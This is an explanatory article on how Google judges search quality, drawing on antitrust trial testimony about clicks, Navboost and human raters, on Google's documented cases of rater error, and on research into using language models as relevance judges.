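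Comparing pages for the same query removes some of this noise. If everyone who searches for a dentist's phone number leaves quickly, the short visits don't disadvantage any one page. But people will stay longer on a page with the number at the bottom than on one with the number at the top. A rule that always rewarded long clicks would favour the worse page, and collecting more clicks would not correct this.

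### Rare queries and old pages

Click counts are least reliable for rare queries. As an invented example, suppose half of the people who make a certain search would click on a particular page. In a sample of 1,000 searches, the share who clicked would typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. If Google divided those searches evenly between two device types and 50 regions, each group would contain only ten searches, and the typical error would be about 16 points. One page could then easily look twice as popular as an equally good one. Splitting the counts this way makes them fit each group of users better, but also less reliable, because each count is based on fewer clicks.

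Position bias can also make an early lead permanent. In his 2025 call, Nayak recalled an early signal that compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google showed it. For the query "currency conversion", the first result might be reasonable but no better than the second. It would still get more clicks because of its position, and those clicks would keep it there. A Google engineer later changed the calculation to account for position.

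A similar loop can favour old pages, since a page that has been at the top for a year may have thousands of clicks when a new page has none. In *Unified Click Prediction*, a set of slides for colleagues, Lehman (2016) wrote that Google had relied more and more on clicks over the previous decade "despite anxieties around grandfathering, discoverability, etc." He did not define grandfathering, but he probably meant that established pages might keep their positions because of clicks they already had. Neither he nor Nayak quantified this bias.

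Google partly handles sudden changes with a system called Instant Glue, which collects the same kinds of data as Glue, but only from the last 24 hours and with a delay of about ten minutes. Oard showed the court an example from a Google document, the query "nice pictures". People who type it normally want attractive images, but on the day of a terrorist attack in Nice, they mainly wanted news and pictures from the French city. Thirteen months of clicks would have pointed to the ordinary meaning, while fresh clicks would lead Google to remove its usual block of images.

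### What clicks can teach a search engine

Lehman told the court that Google used clicks despite these problems because computers couldn't read a web page and work out whether it answered a query, as a person can. Google instead showed pages to people and observed their reactions.

Raters could not provide enough examples. In his 2016 slides, Lehman compared about one million ratings with about 100 billion clicks, or 100,000 clicks per rating. Google had learned from clicks that it was ranking pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title too low for queries that began with "dr". A person searching for "dr" and a vet's surname might well want such a page. Google's set of 15,000 rated queries contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million, roughly as many as all of Google's ratings combined.

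He gave a simpler example in court. Some good pages for a query about cats contain the word "kitten" but not "cat". Google would have trouble learning this from its ratings because few of the rated queries mention cats. With a very large number of clicks, it would have many examples of people who searched for one word and chose a page with the other.

The government's lawyer took the slides to mean that raters gave an incomplete picture of search quality. Lehman replied that he had been writing about how to learn facts and language, not how to measure quality. He considered the IS score the best single metric of quality, although it missed some things, and thought live experiments added useful information. So he thought Google could learn a great deal from clicks but should rely mainly on raters to check the results.

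Lehman's slides also warned against making clicks the goal, because showing people whatever they wanted to click would promote clickbait and push official pages down. He proposed that Google predict what users would click, boost those results, and then patch up the problems with relevance and page quality. "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it," he wrote in his notes. In 2025 Nayak said that Google avoided simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better user experience. Both men thought clicks needed correcting, but Lehman's plan made them central to ranking.

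Lehman made stronger claims in some of his other presentations. In 2017 he said that Google learned most effectively by exchanging information with its users, and in about May 2020 he wrote that learning from search logs was "the main mechanism behind ranking". He told the court that the 2020 talk was partly meant to cheer up the team that kept the logs, who were stuck at home during the pandemic. He added that machine learning was changing quickly and that one important later system used no user data.

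Lehman may have exaggerated to please his audience, but he wrote all three sets of slides before the government sued in October 2020, so he had no lawsuit to influence. The "dvm" example is also stronger evidence than his general statements because it gives the number of examples in each kind of data.

### The cut from 18 months to 13

Even if clicks are valuable, the oldest ones may add little. In 2017 Google reduced Navboost's data from 18 months to 13. Oard quoted testimony about the general trade-off from Nayak, who took part in the launch decision. Nayak said that each extra piece of data helps less than the one before, while processing costs keep rising, so Google looks for a "sweet spot" at which to stop.

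Google tested the smaller version on random traffic, in a side-by-side test with raters and in a live experiment. In the live experiment, Google interleaved the results, so every user saw a single list drawn from both versions. Nayak corrected the government's lawyer, who had described it as an A/B test.

Google then launched the smaller version. Nayak agreed in court that he would not have approved it without adequate experimentation.

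Interleaving is more sensitive than an A/B test, but its result is still an average, so a small loss on rare queries could go unnoticed. Thirteen months of clicks are more than enough for a common query, but the five months that were cut may have held the only clicks for a rare one. Thirteen months also include every yearly event at least once, which six months would not.

Nayak told the court that the decision "wasn't so important" in the scheme of things, though each side could use it. Google chose to give up more than a quarter of the data, which suggests that it expected little benefit from the oldest clicks. But it kept storing and processing 13 months of clicks, and Oard argued that it would not have paid for this if the data had stopped being useful. Diminishing returns, he said, "are not vanishing returns". Neither argument shows how good Google's results would be with only a fraction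 of its clicks.

### Fox's experiment

Google asked Fox to test how much its search quality depended on the amount of user data available for training. This mattered to the case because the government argued that Google's contracts to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers had deprived rivals of the users whose clicks they needed to improve.

Fox compared a frozen copy of Google with a version in which several components had been retrained on less user data. He measured the difference in IS points and compared it with the difference between Google and Bing.

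| Comparison | Difference in IS points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Bing | 3.924 | ± 0.328 |
| Google with more and less user data | 0.113 | ± 0.117 |

Taking user data away from Google lowered its score by only 2.9% of the gap between it and Bing. If a lack of user data explained Bing's lower score, the loss should have been much larger. The margin of error is larger than the loss, so the true effect could have been zero. At the upper end of the margin, it would have been 0.23 points, or about 6% of the gap. When a lawyer asked Fox what accounted for the other 97% of the gap, he said he had only guesses, but that it was not user interaction data.

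On Nayak's scale, losing all of Wikipedia is a drop of about half a point. The loss Fox measured was a little under a quarter of that drop, and the gap with Bing was almost eight times as large as the drop.

### Oard's objections

Oard objected that the experiment left most of Google untouched. Google retrained only six components, which it chose for their expected effect on the ranking of ordinary web links, not on spelling correction, the index, search features or the arrangement of the whole page. Fox never stated that Glue was one of the six. If Glue kept all its data, the experimental version of Google still benefited from a great many clicks, even with less data for Navboost.

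Even the retrained components could have only a limited effect on the IS score wherever search features took the top places on the page.

Oard's next objection concerned how Google sets up Navboost. Google chooses the settings in Navboost's formulas to maximise raters' IS scores on a set of queries, so raters' judgements determine how much click counts affect the ranking. Google does something similar with the other retrained components that Oard listed, including RankBrain and DeepRank.

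Oard complained that "teaching to the test" inflated Google's lead over Bing. The same practice could also have made the loss Fox measured too small. If Google takes away some of a component's clicks and then adjusts the component to score well with raters, the adjustment may offset part of the loss in IS score. Users might still notice a difference that the score does not measure.

He found other problems with the comparison between the search engines. Google had its raters judge results as they would appear on a phone. In a 2020 document, its staff had written that on desktop, "Google is comparable to Bing". When Google copied Bing's pages for raters to assess, Bing did not have the user's location and so gave worse local results. Another method used live links and gave both search engines the location, but Bing's page had maps and listings while Google's had only plain links.

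Correcting the gap would not by itself change Fox's conclusion. If the true gap were two points instead of almost four, a loss of 0.113 would still be less than 6% of it. Oard's case depends more on benefits that the experiment did not measure.

Some of these benefits come from people rather than software. John Giannandrea, who ran Google's search division before he moved to Apple, agreed in court that more queries give engineers more opportunities to find patterns and improve the algorithm. Nayak had said before the trial that his staff often study queries with low IS scores to find out what Google is missing. Fox removed clicks from the search engine's training, but he could not remove the ideas engineers had already got from clicks over years of improving it.

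A frozen copy also cannot benefit from new clicks like those in the "nice pictures" example. The average does not show differences between queries. Oard calculated that having less data substantially affected rare queries, though the size of the effect remains confidential. Raters also miss some problems, so some harm to users might not have reduced the score.

All of these omissions would tend to make Fox's estimate too low, but Oard's public slides don't show by how much. The true effect would have to be about 17 times Fox's estimate to explain half of the measured gap with Bing. The experiment is good evidence that Google could lose some training data from six components without a large fall in its IS score, but it is much weaker evidence about how good a search engine would be if it had never had Google's users.

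### The court's findings on user data

In August 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. He found that user data improved search quality directly and at every stage of the search process, a view much closer to Oard's than to Fox's.

Mehta also wrote that the 13 months of click data behind Navboost equaled more than 17 years of Bing's, while Oard estimated more than 13 years. On these figures, Google collected 12 to 16 times as much click data as Bing each month. A rival of Bing's size would therefore have about 6% to 8% of Google's data over the same period. The 2017 cut left Google with 72% of its earlier data, so it is weak evidence about such a rival's position.

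In September 2025 Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue, including Navboost's, with qualified competitors at least twice during the six-year judgment. Google must also share the click and query data it used to train RankEmbed, a deep learning system that finds pages by meaning even when they lack some of the query's words. It does not have to share its models or its raters' scores. Competitors will therefore receive clicks without the ratings Google uses to decide how much those clicks should count, and will need their own raters or some other way to decide.

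Witnesses from DuckDuckGo, Microsoft and Yahoo had testified that Google's data would help them improve. They stood to gain from the order, but they agreed with Google's engineers that clicks were scarce for rare queries. DuckDuckGo's witness expected the data to help most with those queries and thought it could save the company years of work.

The opinion also contains evidence that the amount of data matters less than it used to. Google trains RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it used for earlier ranking models, yet gets better results. Mehta ordered Google to share this data anyway, because it had contributed to Google's lead. He refused to include the data Google uses to train its Gemini AI models. The government had not shown that clicks gave Google's AI products an advantage over their competitors, and Google does not use click and query data in the first stage of Gemini's training.

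Google objected that rivals could use the shared data to train a language model to imitate its ranking. Nayak had said in his 2025 call that even a few hundred pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate some signals. This is consistent with Fox's claim that large volumes of clicks added little, because a rival might learn a lot about Google's methods from a small sample of results that already reflect years of engineering and rating. If Nayak was right, the data's value to a competitor comes from Google's own decisions as well as its users' clicks.

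The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) issued its final judgment on December 5, 2025, and both sides appealed. The government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October 2026, Google asked the court to overturn the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly requested oral arguments as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). As of December 5, 2026, the appeals court had not ruled, and Mehta's findings on user data still stood.

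## Google's page-quality changes, which raters liked and live tests did not

In most of the Bing comparisons, raters' judgments and users' clicks agreed on which results were better. At Google, the two tended to disagree about changes that improved page quality by moving reliable pages up and poor ones down. Raters liked these changes, but they often did worse in live experiments.

Nayak described this conflict to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 2023, after Google's lawyer asked why the company ran so many tests with raters when it already had live traffic. He warned that live experiments could be "extremely misleading". He also said Google had noticed, across many changes, that page quality was "a little anticorrelated with clicks", meaning that one tended to fall when the other rose.

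He gave no figures. "A little" suggests a weak tendency, but he also said that live results disappointed "whenever" Google improved page quality, which suggests a consistent tendency. Both could be true if nearly every such change slightly reduced Google's clicks.

### How a better ranking loses clicks

Nayak's main explanation was clickbait, low-quality pages with headlines that people find hard to resist. If Google moves such a page down, some users will still look for it and others will click on nothing. The change then scores worse in the live experiment, even though it did what Google intended.

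An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 people search for "is coffee bad for your heart", and each clicks on at most one result. The top result is a clickbait page titled "The morning drink that is destroying your heart", which raters score at 20 out of 100. An engineer's change moves it from first place to fifth, and the pages in second to fifth place each move up one.

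| Page | Rating | Old place | Clicks before | New place | Clicks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 20 | 1 | 400 | 5 | 60 |
| Hospital | 90 | 2 | 150 | 1 | 330 |
| Heart charity | 80 | 3 | 70 | 2 | 130 |
| Newspaper | 60 | 4 | 40 | 3 | 60 |
| Forum thread | 40 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| Total | | | 680 | | 610 |

With the position weights Oard gave, the IS score for this query rises from 50.2 to 71.8, and raters would consider the change a great success.

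In the live experiment, the share of searches with a click falls from 68% to 61%, so more people seem to have given up. The average click also moves down the page, from position 1.7 to 2.0, partly because 60 people scroll down to the clickbait page. An engineer who saw only these figures would probably drop the change.

But clicks on the three best pages have doubled, from 260 to 520. The clickbait page lost 340 clicks and the other pages gained only 270, so 70 people no longer click on anything. Perhaps the headline had made them curious about something they didn't need to know. The total falls because every click counts equally, whether it is on the clickbait page or the hospital's page.

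Counting only long clicks might solve the problem. Suppose three quarters of the clicks on the other four pages are long, but only a quarter of those on the clickbait page are, because most people recognize it as clickbait and leave. The number of long clicks then rises from 310 to about 428, and the live experiment's result matches the raters' judgment.

If the clickbait page has the same share of long clicks as the other pages, total long clicks fall from 510 to about 458, and the experiment again shows a loss. In this example, the result changes when about 60% of the clicks on the clickbait page are long.

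Interleaving wouldn't solve the problem and would only reach the wrong answer sooner than an A/B test. Whichever ranking wins the first coin toss, the old one supplies the clickbait page and the new one supplies the hospital page, so every click from someone who falls for the headline counts in favor of the old ranking.

### Why small improvements cost clicks

Nayak limited his claim to improvements "on the margins" and said that page quality was good in the long term. The conflict at the margins may have a cause besides clickbait, although he did not mention one.

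Google has been improving its search engine for years, and changes that raise both page quality and clicks are easy to approve, so they should run out first. The remaining page-quality improvements would then more often reduce clicks, even if users generally like reliable pages.

Google's use of clicks in its ranking would strengthen this effect. Navboost has already moved up the pages that people like to click for each query, so reordering the results for some other reason is likely to reduce clicks.

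If this explanation is right, Google has already made most of the improvements that required no trade-off, and the negative relation isn't evidence that users dislike reliable pages.

Google's ranking formula also weighs page quality against clicks. Nayak said Google's page-quality signals had largely nothing to do with clicks. The formula balances them against the results of deep learning systems such as RankBrain, which Google trains partly on clicks. The launch reviewers therefore face a choice that Google's engineers have already had to make in the formula.

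### Why Google put the rater score first

A live experiment shows what users do, but somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as success. Google decides this in advance when it writes the guidelines for its raters. Nayak said the guidelines gave the company a clear sense of what it thought great search was, and that live experiments were not a great "top-line metric", the main number by which a company judges itself.

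Guidelines also let Google change how it defines quality. If it decides that medical advice should come from a reliable source, it can add this to the guidelines, and raters will start marking down anonymous advice. Google has no similar way to stop users from clicking on exciting headlines.

The main weakness of the rater score, IS, is that it partly measures how well results fit Google's own idea of a good page. If that idea is wrong, the score can rise while users get worse results. Nayak answered this concern with a study in which people used Google more when IS was higher.

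Another risk is that reviewers who expect page-quality changes to lose clicks could excuse any bad live result. In the coffee example, they could test the excuse by checking which pages lost clicks, and only the clickbait page did. If the hospital page had also lost clicks after moving to the top, clickbait could not explain the loss.

Oard described a similar way of reading the evidence when Google's lawyer cross-examined him in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He said he would look at whether the results contradicted each other and whether they fitted what the engineers had intended, which he called "a matter for judgment", rather than ask which method showed the larger difference. Engineers who set out to demote clickbait should expect fewer clicks on it, but the same drop would be a warning if they had only changed the font.

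Even a careful reviewer could misjudge whether the users or the raters were right, because click counts don't show this. Suppose the top page had been a forum thread in which heart patients shared useful experiences, and raters had scored it at 20 because none of the patients had medical credentials. The users would be right and the raters wrong, but the live experiment could produce exactly the same figures as in the table.

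### Norvig's remarks in 2008

Google's preference for raters is much older than the trial. In 2008 Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, discussed search quality with the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman, who blogged about the conversation. Tunkelang's *How Google Measures Search Quality* summarises Rajaraman's post. According to this summary, Google judged quality by having large numbers of raters score the results of different ranking algorithms for randomly chosen queries, rather than relying on clicks, and used the ratings to guide the development of its search engine.

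Tunkelang was intrigued that Google had so fully adopted the Cranfield paradigm, a method of testing search systems on a fixed set of queries for which people have judged the relevance of the results.

Some of his readers couldn't believe that Google would leave so much user data unused. Others saw good reasons besides clickbait for using raters. One pointed out that some relevant pages are found only by unusual algorithms, whose results are too poor on average to show to even a few users. Raters can judge those pages without making anyone's search results worse.

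Another comment was that clicks can't show that the twelfth result belongs in second place, because users rarely click past the first ten. Clicks may show whether Google should swap the second and third results, though noise could hide the difference. Live experiments can test moving the twelfth result up, but only after an engineer has thought of the change.

The doubters were right that Google used its click data, since it already had Navboost and ran live experiments. If Norvig's remarks reached Tunkelang accurately, they described how Google judged its rankings, not how it produced them. The remarks had passed through two other people, so they are weak evidence of the details. But they make it unlikely that Google's lawyers invented the preference for raters fifteen years later.

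### What Google's managers looked at

In December 2020, Nayak's team presented its goals for 2021 to the search quality staff. One of the most important was to keep Google's search quality ahead of the rest of the industry. The team measured this with the IS score and the page-quality score, not with clicks.

In an April 2020 email, Ben Gomes, then the head of search, listed his priorities for the next update on Google's response to Covid. The first was "Query sets and side-by-sides on key COVID queries", both of which use raters. Nayak replied that his team had a good query set and had compared Google's results with Bing's side by side. He said Google did very well overall and the team was studying the queries on which it had lost.

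The two men wrote these emails six months before the government sued, so they were not preparing evidence about clicks. But they wanted to compare Google with Bing, and live experiments are poorly suited to that. When Judge Mehta asked Oard what such an experiment would look like, Oard described a hypothetical one in which Google would retrain its search engine on about as much user data as Bing had, then give that version to one user in 20. If those users left pages sooner or stopped using the search engine, he might conclude that the missing data had a substantial effect.

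Oard suggested two measures, both harder for clickbait to distort than a count of all clicks. The emails show that Google's managers trusted raters to compare search engines, but not what the managers did when a live experiment contradicted the raters about a launch.

For years, delays were another drawback that could not really stop a launch in review. In June 2017, Google's staff found that Bing's results reached people's phones about 300 milliseconds sooner than Google's. Staff complained in an internal presentation that Google raised the alarm about delays every couple of years and then ended up in the same position.

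Reviewers gave quality more weight than speed, and raters scoring single pages can easily overlook speed. The reviewers didn't necessarily ignore users, since Nayak said that much of the delay came from images and that users liked pages with more of them.

### The documents Oard cited

Oard argued that live measures mattered more to Google than Nayak's testimony implied. He titled one slide "Live Experiment Metrics Provide Crucial Insights" and cited a June 2016 Google document, exhibit DX0080. For his claim that user data was key to launch decisions, he cited a December 2018 document, exhibit UPX0876. Both documents predate the lawsuit.

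Outsiders can see little more than Oard's headings. The public version of his slide on the 2016 document is redacted. The list of government exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023) skips from UPX0853 to UPX0889, omitting the 2018 document. DX0080 is also missing from its expected place in the numbering.

Even if both headings are accurate, they don't contradict Nayak, because live results can be key to a decision without being the main measure of quality. For example, reviewers might reject a feature with a high rater score because a live experiment showed that it confused people. Oard used the 2018 document to argue that user data helped Google's engineers and managers evaluate ideas and choose between them, not that it outweighed other evidence when the two conflicted.

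Oard was also more moderate under cross-examination than in his headings. He agreed that tests with raters were valuable and called the two methods complementary, because each could reveal things the other missed. When asked whether one dominated as a proper measure, he said only that both were valuable.

Nayak moved closer to Oard's position when the government's lawyer questioned him in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He agreed that Google based launch decisions on a combination of human evaluations, live-traffic studies, and practical matters such as complexity and capacity. Their remaining difference was that Nayak still ranked the rater score first, while Oard ranked neither method first.

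Some of Google's staff had doubts about the rater score too. A 2019 presentation for the search quality team included the warning "Performance that rocks metrics may not impress users." The reason given was that a user may have spent years on a subject that a rater has only a few minutes to grasp. Nayak accepted that a system with a high IS score might not be better for users. He added that particular users might be dissatisfied with a change that improved the score, but that across all users the score seemed to track how helpful Google was.

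An internal newsletter about DeepRank drew a similar distinction. It said that raters use language and common sense to "guesstimate" relevance, and that DeepRank could probably learn to do this. But it also said that DeepRank would need a vast amount of knowledge about the world to capture users' preferences completely, and had no room to store it. So at least some of the people who built Google's ranking saw raters' judgements as an estimate of what users wanted, though they did not say what a reviewer should do when that estimate and users' behaviour disagreed.

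### How far to trust the testimony

Nayak testified for Google, which had a lot to gain from playing down clicks because the case was partly about competitors' lack of user data. A filing in the US District Court for the District of Columbia has a section headed "Scale Is Vital For General Search Engines".

Having few users hurts a small competitor less if changes can be judged mainly with raters, because it can pay for ratings. With live experiments, it has to wait much longer for each result. Nayak's account made a shortage of users look less harmful, but the plaintiffs, whose witness was Oard, wanted the court to believe the opposite.

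Nayak's account of the mechanism is the easiest part to believe. The coffee example shows that a demotion can reduce total clicks while sending more people to good pages, and it requires no assumption about Google's motives. Lehman's 2016 warning about clickbait also supports the account, because he gave it in a presentation that argued for using clicks more.

It is harder to check how often the conflict occurs. Nayak had led the search quality team for many years and was in a good position to know, but he offered no chart or launch report showing how often live results got worse when page quality improved, or by how much. Without those figures, nobody outside Google can tell whether the typical loss was large enough to threaten a launch.

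There is good evidence that Google treated the rater score as its main measure and live experiments as further evidence. The main evidence that reviewers sided with raters when raters and live experiments disagreed about page quality is Nayak's testimony, which older remarks support. The 2017 cut to Navboost's data is one of the few launches with public test results, but it can't settle whether reviewers favored raters because no test found a meaningful difference.

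No public record shows how many changes Google launched after they did worse in a live experiment, or how many its reviewers rejected because users reacted badly to results that raters had liked.

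## When Google's raters were wrong

Google trusted its raters more than clicks to judge page quality, but raters can also mislead a search engine. Paul Haahr, a senior engineer on Google's ranking team, described two such cases in March 2016 at SMX West, a conference for search marketers. He later made his slides private, but several people published notes on the talk. The fullest notes are in Sugarrae's *A Call for a Search Discussion*. Bruce Clay's *How Google Works* confirms both cases, as does Collins (2016) in *How Google Works*.

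### Content farms and the page-quality score

Between about 2009 and 2011, Google received many complaints about low-quality results. (Collins dates the problem from 2008.) The trouble came from content farms, websites that publish large numbers of cheaply produced articles on whatever people search for. Meanwhile, the scores from Google's raters kept going up.

The raters judged relevance, as Google had asked. A content farm that writes an article for each popular query can produce very relevant pages, even if the writers know nothing about the subject.

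Suppose a content farm's page about a rash scores 85 for relevance and 20 for quality, while a dermatologist's page scores 75 and 90. A change moves the content farm's page from second place to first, ahead of the dermatologist's. With the position weights Oard gave, the relevance score for the query rises by 2.2 points. A quality score calculated the same way would fall by 15.4 points, but Google didn't have one yet.

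Google then defined a separate measure of page quality. By the time of Haahr's talk, raters scored each result on two sliders, one for page quality and one, called "Needs Met", for relevance. The page-quality slider covered the author's expertise, the page's authority on its topic and whether people could trust it. Raters also considered the website's reputation, the amount of useful content and any unhelpful ads.

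| Needs Met grade | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Fully meets | The CNN website for the query "CNN" |
| Highly meets | A comprehensive page by an expert on the topic |
| Moderately meets | Useful information, but not complete or very authoritative |
| Slightly meets | A page about the 2010 model for the query "Honda Odyssey" |
| Fails to meet | The website of Subaru, a Japanese company, for "German cars" |

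With separate scores, Google's engineers could also develop signals for quality apart from those for relevance. Collins connects this to Panda, the ranking change that Google used against content farms, though Haahr didn't mention Panda.

Academic researchers had a similar problem with TREC, a long-running series of tests in which research groups try search systems on shared queries. TREC historically rewarded systems for finding pages on the right topic, but not for finding credible ones. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024) say in *What Matters in a Measure?* that this led to better models of topic but little work on credibility, and they warn against confusing a measure with the goal behind it.

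The page-quality score that later disagreed with clicks began as a correction to the raters' relevance score. Complaints alerted Google to the problem, which its rater scores had not shown. Clicks might not have revealed it any sooner, because people click on pages that seem to match their query.

### The fertilizer map

In Haahr's other case, the raters made the mistake. Someone who searches for "texas farm fertilizer" is looking for a brand of fertilizer that home improvement stores sell. Google put three local results and a map to the company's headquarters at the top of the page. Few of these searchers want to go there, but raters on average rated the map close to "highly meets".

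The error went beyond one query. Google was running a series of experiments that showed maps more often, and raters kept scoring the maps highly.

A shared error like this is worse than an occasional slip. The average score stays low if only one rater in five likes a useless map, but if nearly all of them like it, hiring more raters only makes Google more confident in the wrong score.

Suppose a change adds maps to 300 of the 15,000 queries in a set, and raters' scores rise by 10 points on each. If the score for the set is a plain average, it rises by 0.2 points, which is a lot on a scale where all of Wikipedia is worth half a point. Now suppose the raters are right about 200 of the maps, but the other 100 make the results 30 points worse for users. The change then makes the set about 0.07 points worse overall.

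Accounts differ on how Google noticed the mistake. Bruce Clay credits live experiments, and Collins writes that the extra maps worked poorly for real users. But according to Collins (2016), in *Q&A with Paul Haahr, Ranking Engineer at Google, SMX West 2016*, Haahr said after the talk that Google's report had listed the fertilizer query as a win and that he had caught the error himself. Both could be true, since a live experiment can show that a change disappoints users, but somebody still has to read the queries to find out why.

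Haahr thought raters did a good job overall but got excited about certain features, even ones that added nothing. He also admitted that they often favoured familiar brands. Google has other metrics to counteract this bias. He said many small websites still got good quality ratings because the raters were thorough.

### Checking ratings and correcting the guidelines

Google's report on each experiment includes every query and classifies the wins and losses. An engineer who doubts the overall result can look up individual queries and check what the raters scored, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can Drill Into Search Quality Raters Results To Learn More* (2016) explains. Sometimes this check leads the team to reconsider a launch.

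When Google finds the same mistake across many queries, which Haahr called a "pattern of losses", it adds examples to the rater guidelines. After the fertilizer case, it added examples where a map fails to meet the user's needs because the user is unlikely to go to the place. They included newspapers, a lottery office and radio stations, which people generally want to listen to rather than visit.

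Engineers have more reason to check losses than wins for rater errors, because losses can stop their launch. But a team that checked only its losses would have missed the raters' error on the fertilizer map, which counted as a win.

New guidelines also make raters less independent. Once Google tells raters that a certain kind of map is bad, their low scores for such maps reflect the guidelines rather than users' dislike of the maps. If the engineers have misunderstood what users want, the raters will repeat the mistake.

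The correction also doesn't change ratings that Google has already collected. Google reuses old ratings in new experiments, so its scores wouldn't fully reflect the new rule until raters rated the affected maps again.

Live experiments can provide a more independent check, but Haahr also gave examples of misleading clicks. Google once measured how often people went on to the second page of results, taking this as a sign that the first page was poor. The measure was easy to distort, because adding white space to the page made people less likely to go on.

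In another long-running experiment, Google swapped the second and fourth results for 0.02% of users. Many more people then clicked the first result, although Google hadn't changed it. According to Haahr, they looked at the new second result, found it very poor and settled for the first. An engineer who counted clicks on the top result would have thought the swap improved the page. Yet in the study by Chapelle and colleagues, this was the most reliable A/B measure for identifying the known winner.

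### Blind spots in Google's own documents

Google's engineers knew that raters had trouble with certain kinds of query. Oard showed the court two warnings from Google's 2018 presentation *Ranking for Research*: raters "may not understand technical queries", and they can't accurately judge how popular anything is. Google also listed the faults of live experiments in the presentation, under the theme "Great search, not great metrics".

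A programmer who searches for an error message may recognize the right solution at once, while a rater may be unable to tell it from a wrong one that contains the same words.

Popularity is hard to judge because one person can't observe it. If two singers have the same name, a rater can read about both but has to guess which one most people want. Google's click counts would show this directly.

According to a 2021 document that Oard quoted, raters also "don't always pay enough attention to the freshness aspect of relevance". Some don't know what was happening when the user searched, so they undervalue new pages. Reusing old ratings could make this worse. For example, a rating for "nice pictures" from the week before the attack in Nice would have been wrong on the day of the attack.

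Clicks are useful for all three kinds of query because they come from people who know the subject, want a particular thing and are searching at that moment. This is a better argument for live experiments than a general claim that users know best, because it is about the specific queries where they probably do.

Under the heading "Rapid progress is straining evaluation", Google warned internally that a system which "rocks metrics may not impress users". As search engines improve, the remaining differences between good results may be noticeable only to people with some knowledge of the topic.

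In reply to such criticism, Nayak testified to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that raters stand in for the typical user. For the 500-pound picture, that user would want to understand the steps, while an expert might look for something more advanced. Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) include a section titled "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale".

This answer works well for the picture but less well for technical queries. The typical person who searches for an obscure error message is a programmer, so a rater who imagines an ordinary Google user will have the wrong person in mind.

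Raters' errors can also affect how Google interprets clicks. Lehman's 2020 talk, released as Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), explains that search logs contain no explicit judgements of quality. Google starts with a small amount of "ground truth", such as raters' scores, which identifies some results as good and others as bad. It studies what users do with each kind, then looks for the same behaviour in the rest of its logs. For example, if someone clicks on three results, all three are probably bad, because the query was hard. The challenge is to work out which is the most promising.

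If the raters had approved thousands of useless maps, Google could have learned to read users' reactions to those maps as signs of satisfaction. Since Google also tunes Navboost on raters' scores, its click data is not a completely independent check on its raters.

### Language models as raters

Jagnik described how Google's system for testing changes can use a language model instead of a human rater. A model is cheaper and faster, but its ratings are useful only if they reflect what searchers want.

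Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, call this property validity and separate judges into three groups. A "gold" judge knows the topic and had the need behind the query. A "silver" judge knows the topic but didn't have the need, and a "bronze" judge has neither the knowledge nor the need. By these definitions, a Google rater is silver at best, and often bronze for technical queries. A language model is also a third party, because it never needed the information.

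In earlier work on predicting searchers' preferences, Microsoft researchers compared two kinds of third party, human judges and a language model, with gold labels. The model agreed with the gold labels more often than the human judges did, so the researchers described its performance as "superhuman". Companies have since used such models to judge search results at scale.

The comparison with real searchers makes this result convincing, because a disagreement between a model and a rater doesn't by itself show which is wrong. If Google had tested a model by its agreement with raters, the model would have scored well by approving the fertilizer map.

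Whether a model repeats raters' errors depends on what caused them. Replacing raters with a model would not have solved the content-farm problem, because a model asked only about relevance would have rated the same pages highly. A model trained on raters' scores could also learn their preference for maps.

Models have a better chance of avoiding the errors that raters make because they lack time or knowledge. A model may well correctly interpret a programmer's error message that baffles a rater. But models' ability is uneven. Thomas and colleagues found that models detected spam well but seemed poor at evaluating medical text. To judge popularity and freshness, a model would need data on what people want and what has just happened. Without that data, it would have to guess, as raters do.

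Models also make mistakes. A 2024 study by Alaofi and others, described in the 2026 paper, found that simple keyword matches led models to wrongly label pages relevant. The overall figures looked reasonable, and the researchers found the problem only by closely examining cases where models and people disagreed. Other researchers found that changing a single character in the instructions could change a model's answers.

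Human judges are inconsistent too. A judge who rates two nearly identical documents for the same need gives them the same rating only 76% to 85% of the time. The false alarms that Jagnik complained of also concern reliability, which is how stable a measure is. A stable measure can still be wrong. Random differences between many raters partly cancel out, but a single model can repeat the same mistake on every query.

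### When models rate too generously

Newer studies suggest that model judges tend to overrate relevance. *NormasTCU* (2026) found this on a specialized collection of documents in Brazilian Portuguese, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) is about the same problem.

Generous ratings do little harm if every search engine benefits equally. Suppose engine A finds three relevant pages in its top ten and engine B finds two. If a model wrongly accepts two more pages from each, A still leads five to four. But if B returns many pages that repeat the query's words without answering it, the model might wrongly accept one more page from A and four more from B, and B would lead six to four.

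*NormasTCU* considers model judges usable for comparing systems with NDCG or with a measure based on the position of the first relevant result. Both give more weight to results near the top. It considers the judges inadequate for measures that only count relevant pages in the top ten, particularly in specialized fields where few documents are relevant. Asking the models for a rationale made the rankings of the systems more accurate but didn't make the ratings less generous.

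The study also found that when a company or research group can afford only one human judge, a model may provide a stable baseline for comparing search engines on those top-weighted measures. A group of human experts is still the better standard.

Many studies have found that models' ratings agree with people's closely enough to compare whole systems, according to *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026). But good average agreement can hide a group of queries on which the model is consistently wrong. The paper groups similar query-document pairs and measures agreement within each group. Google could use a similar method to look for patterns like the fertilizer maps without waiting for an engineer to notice one.

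### When the judge resembles the search engine

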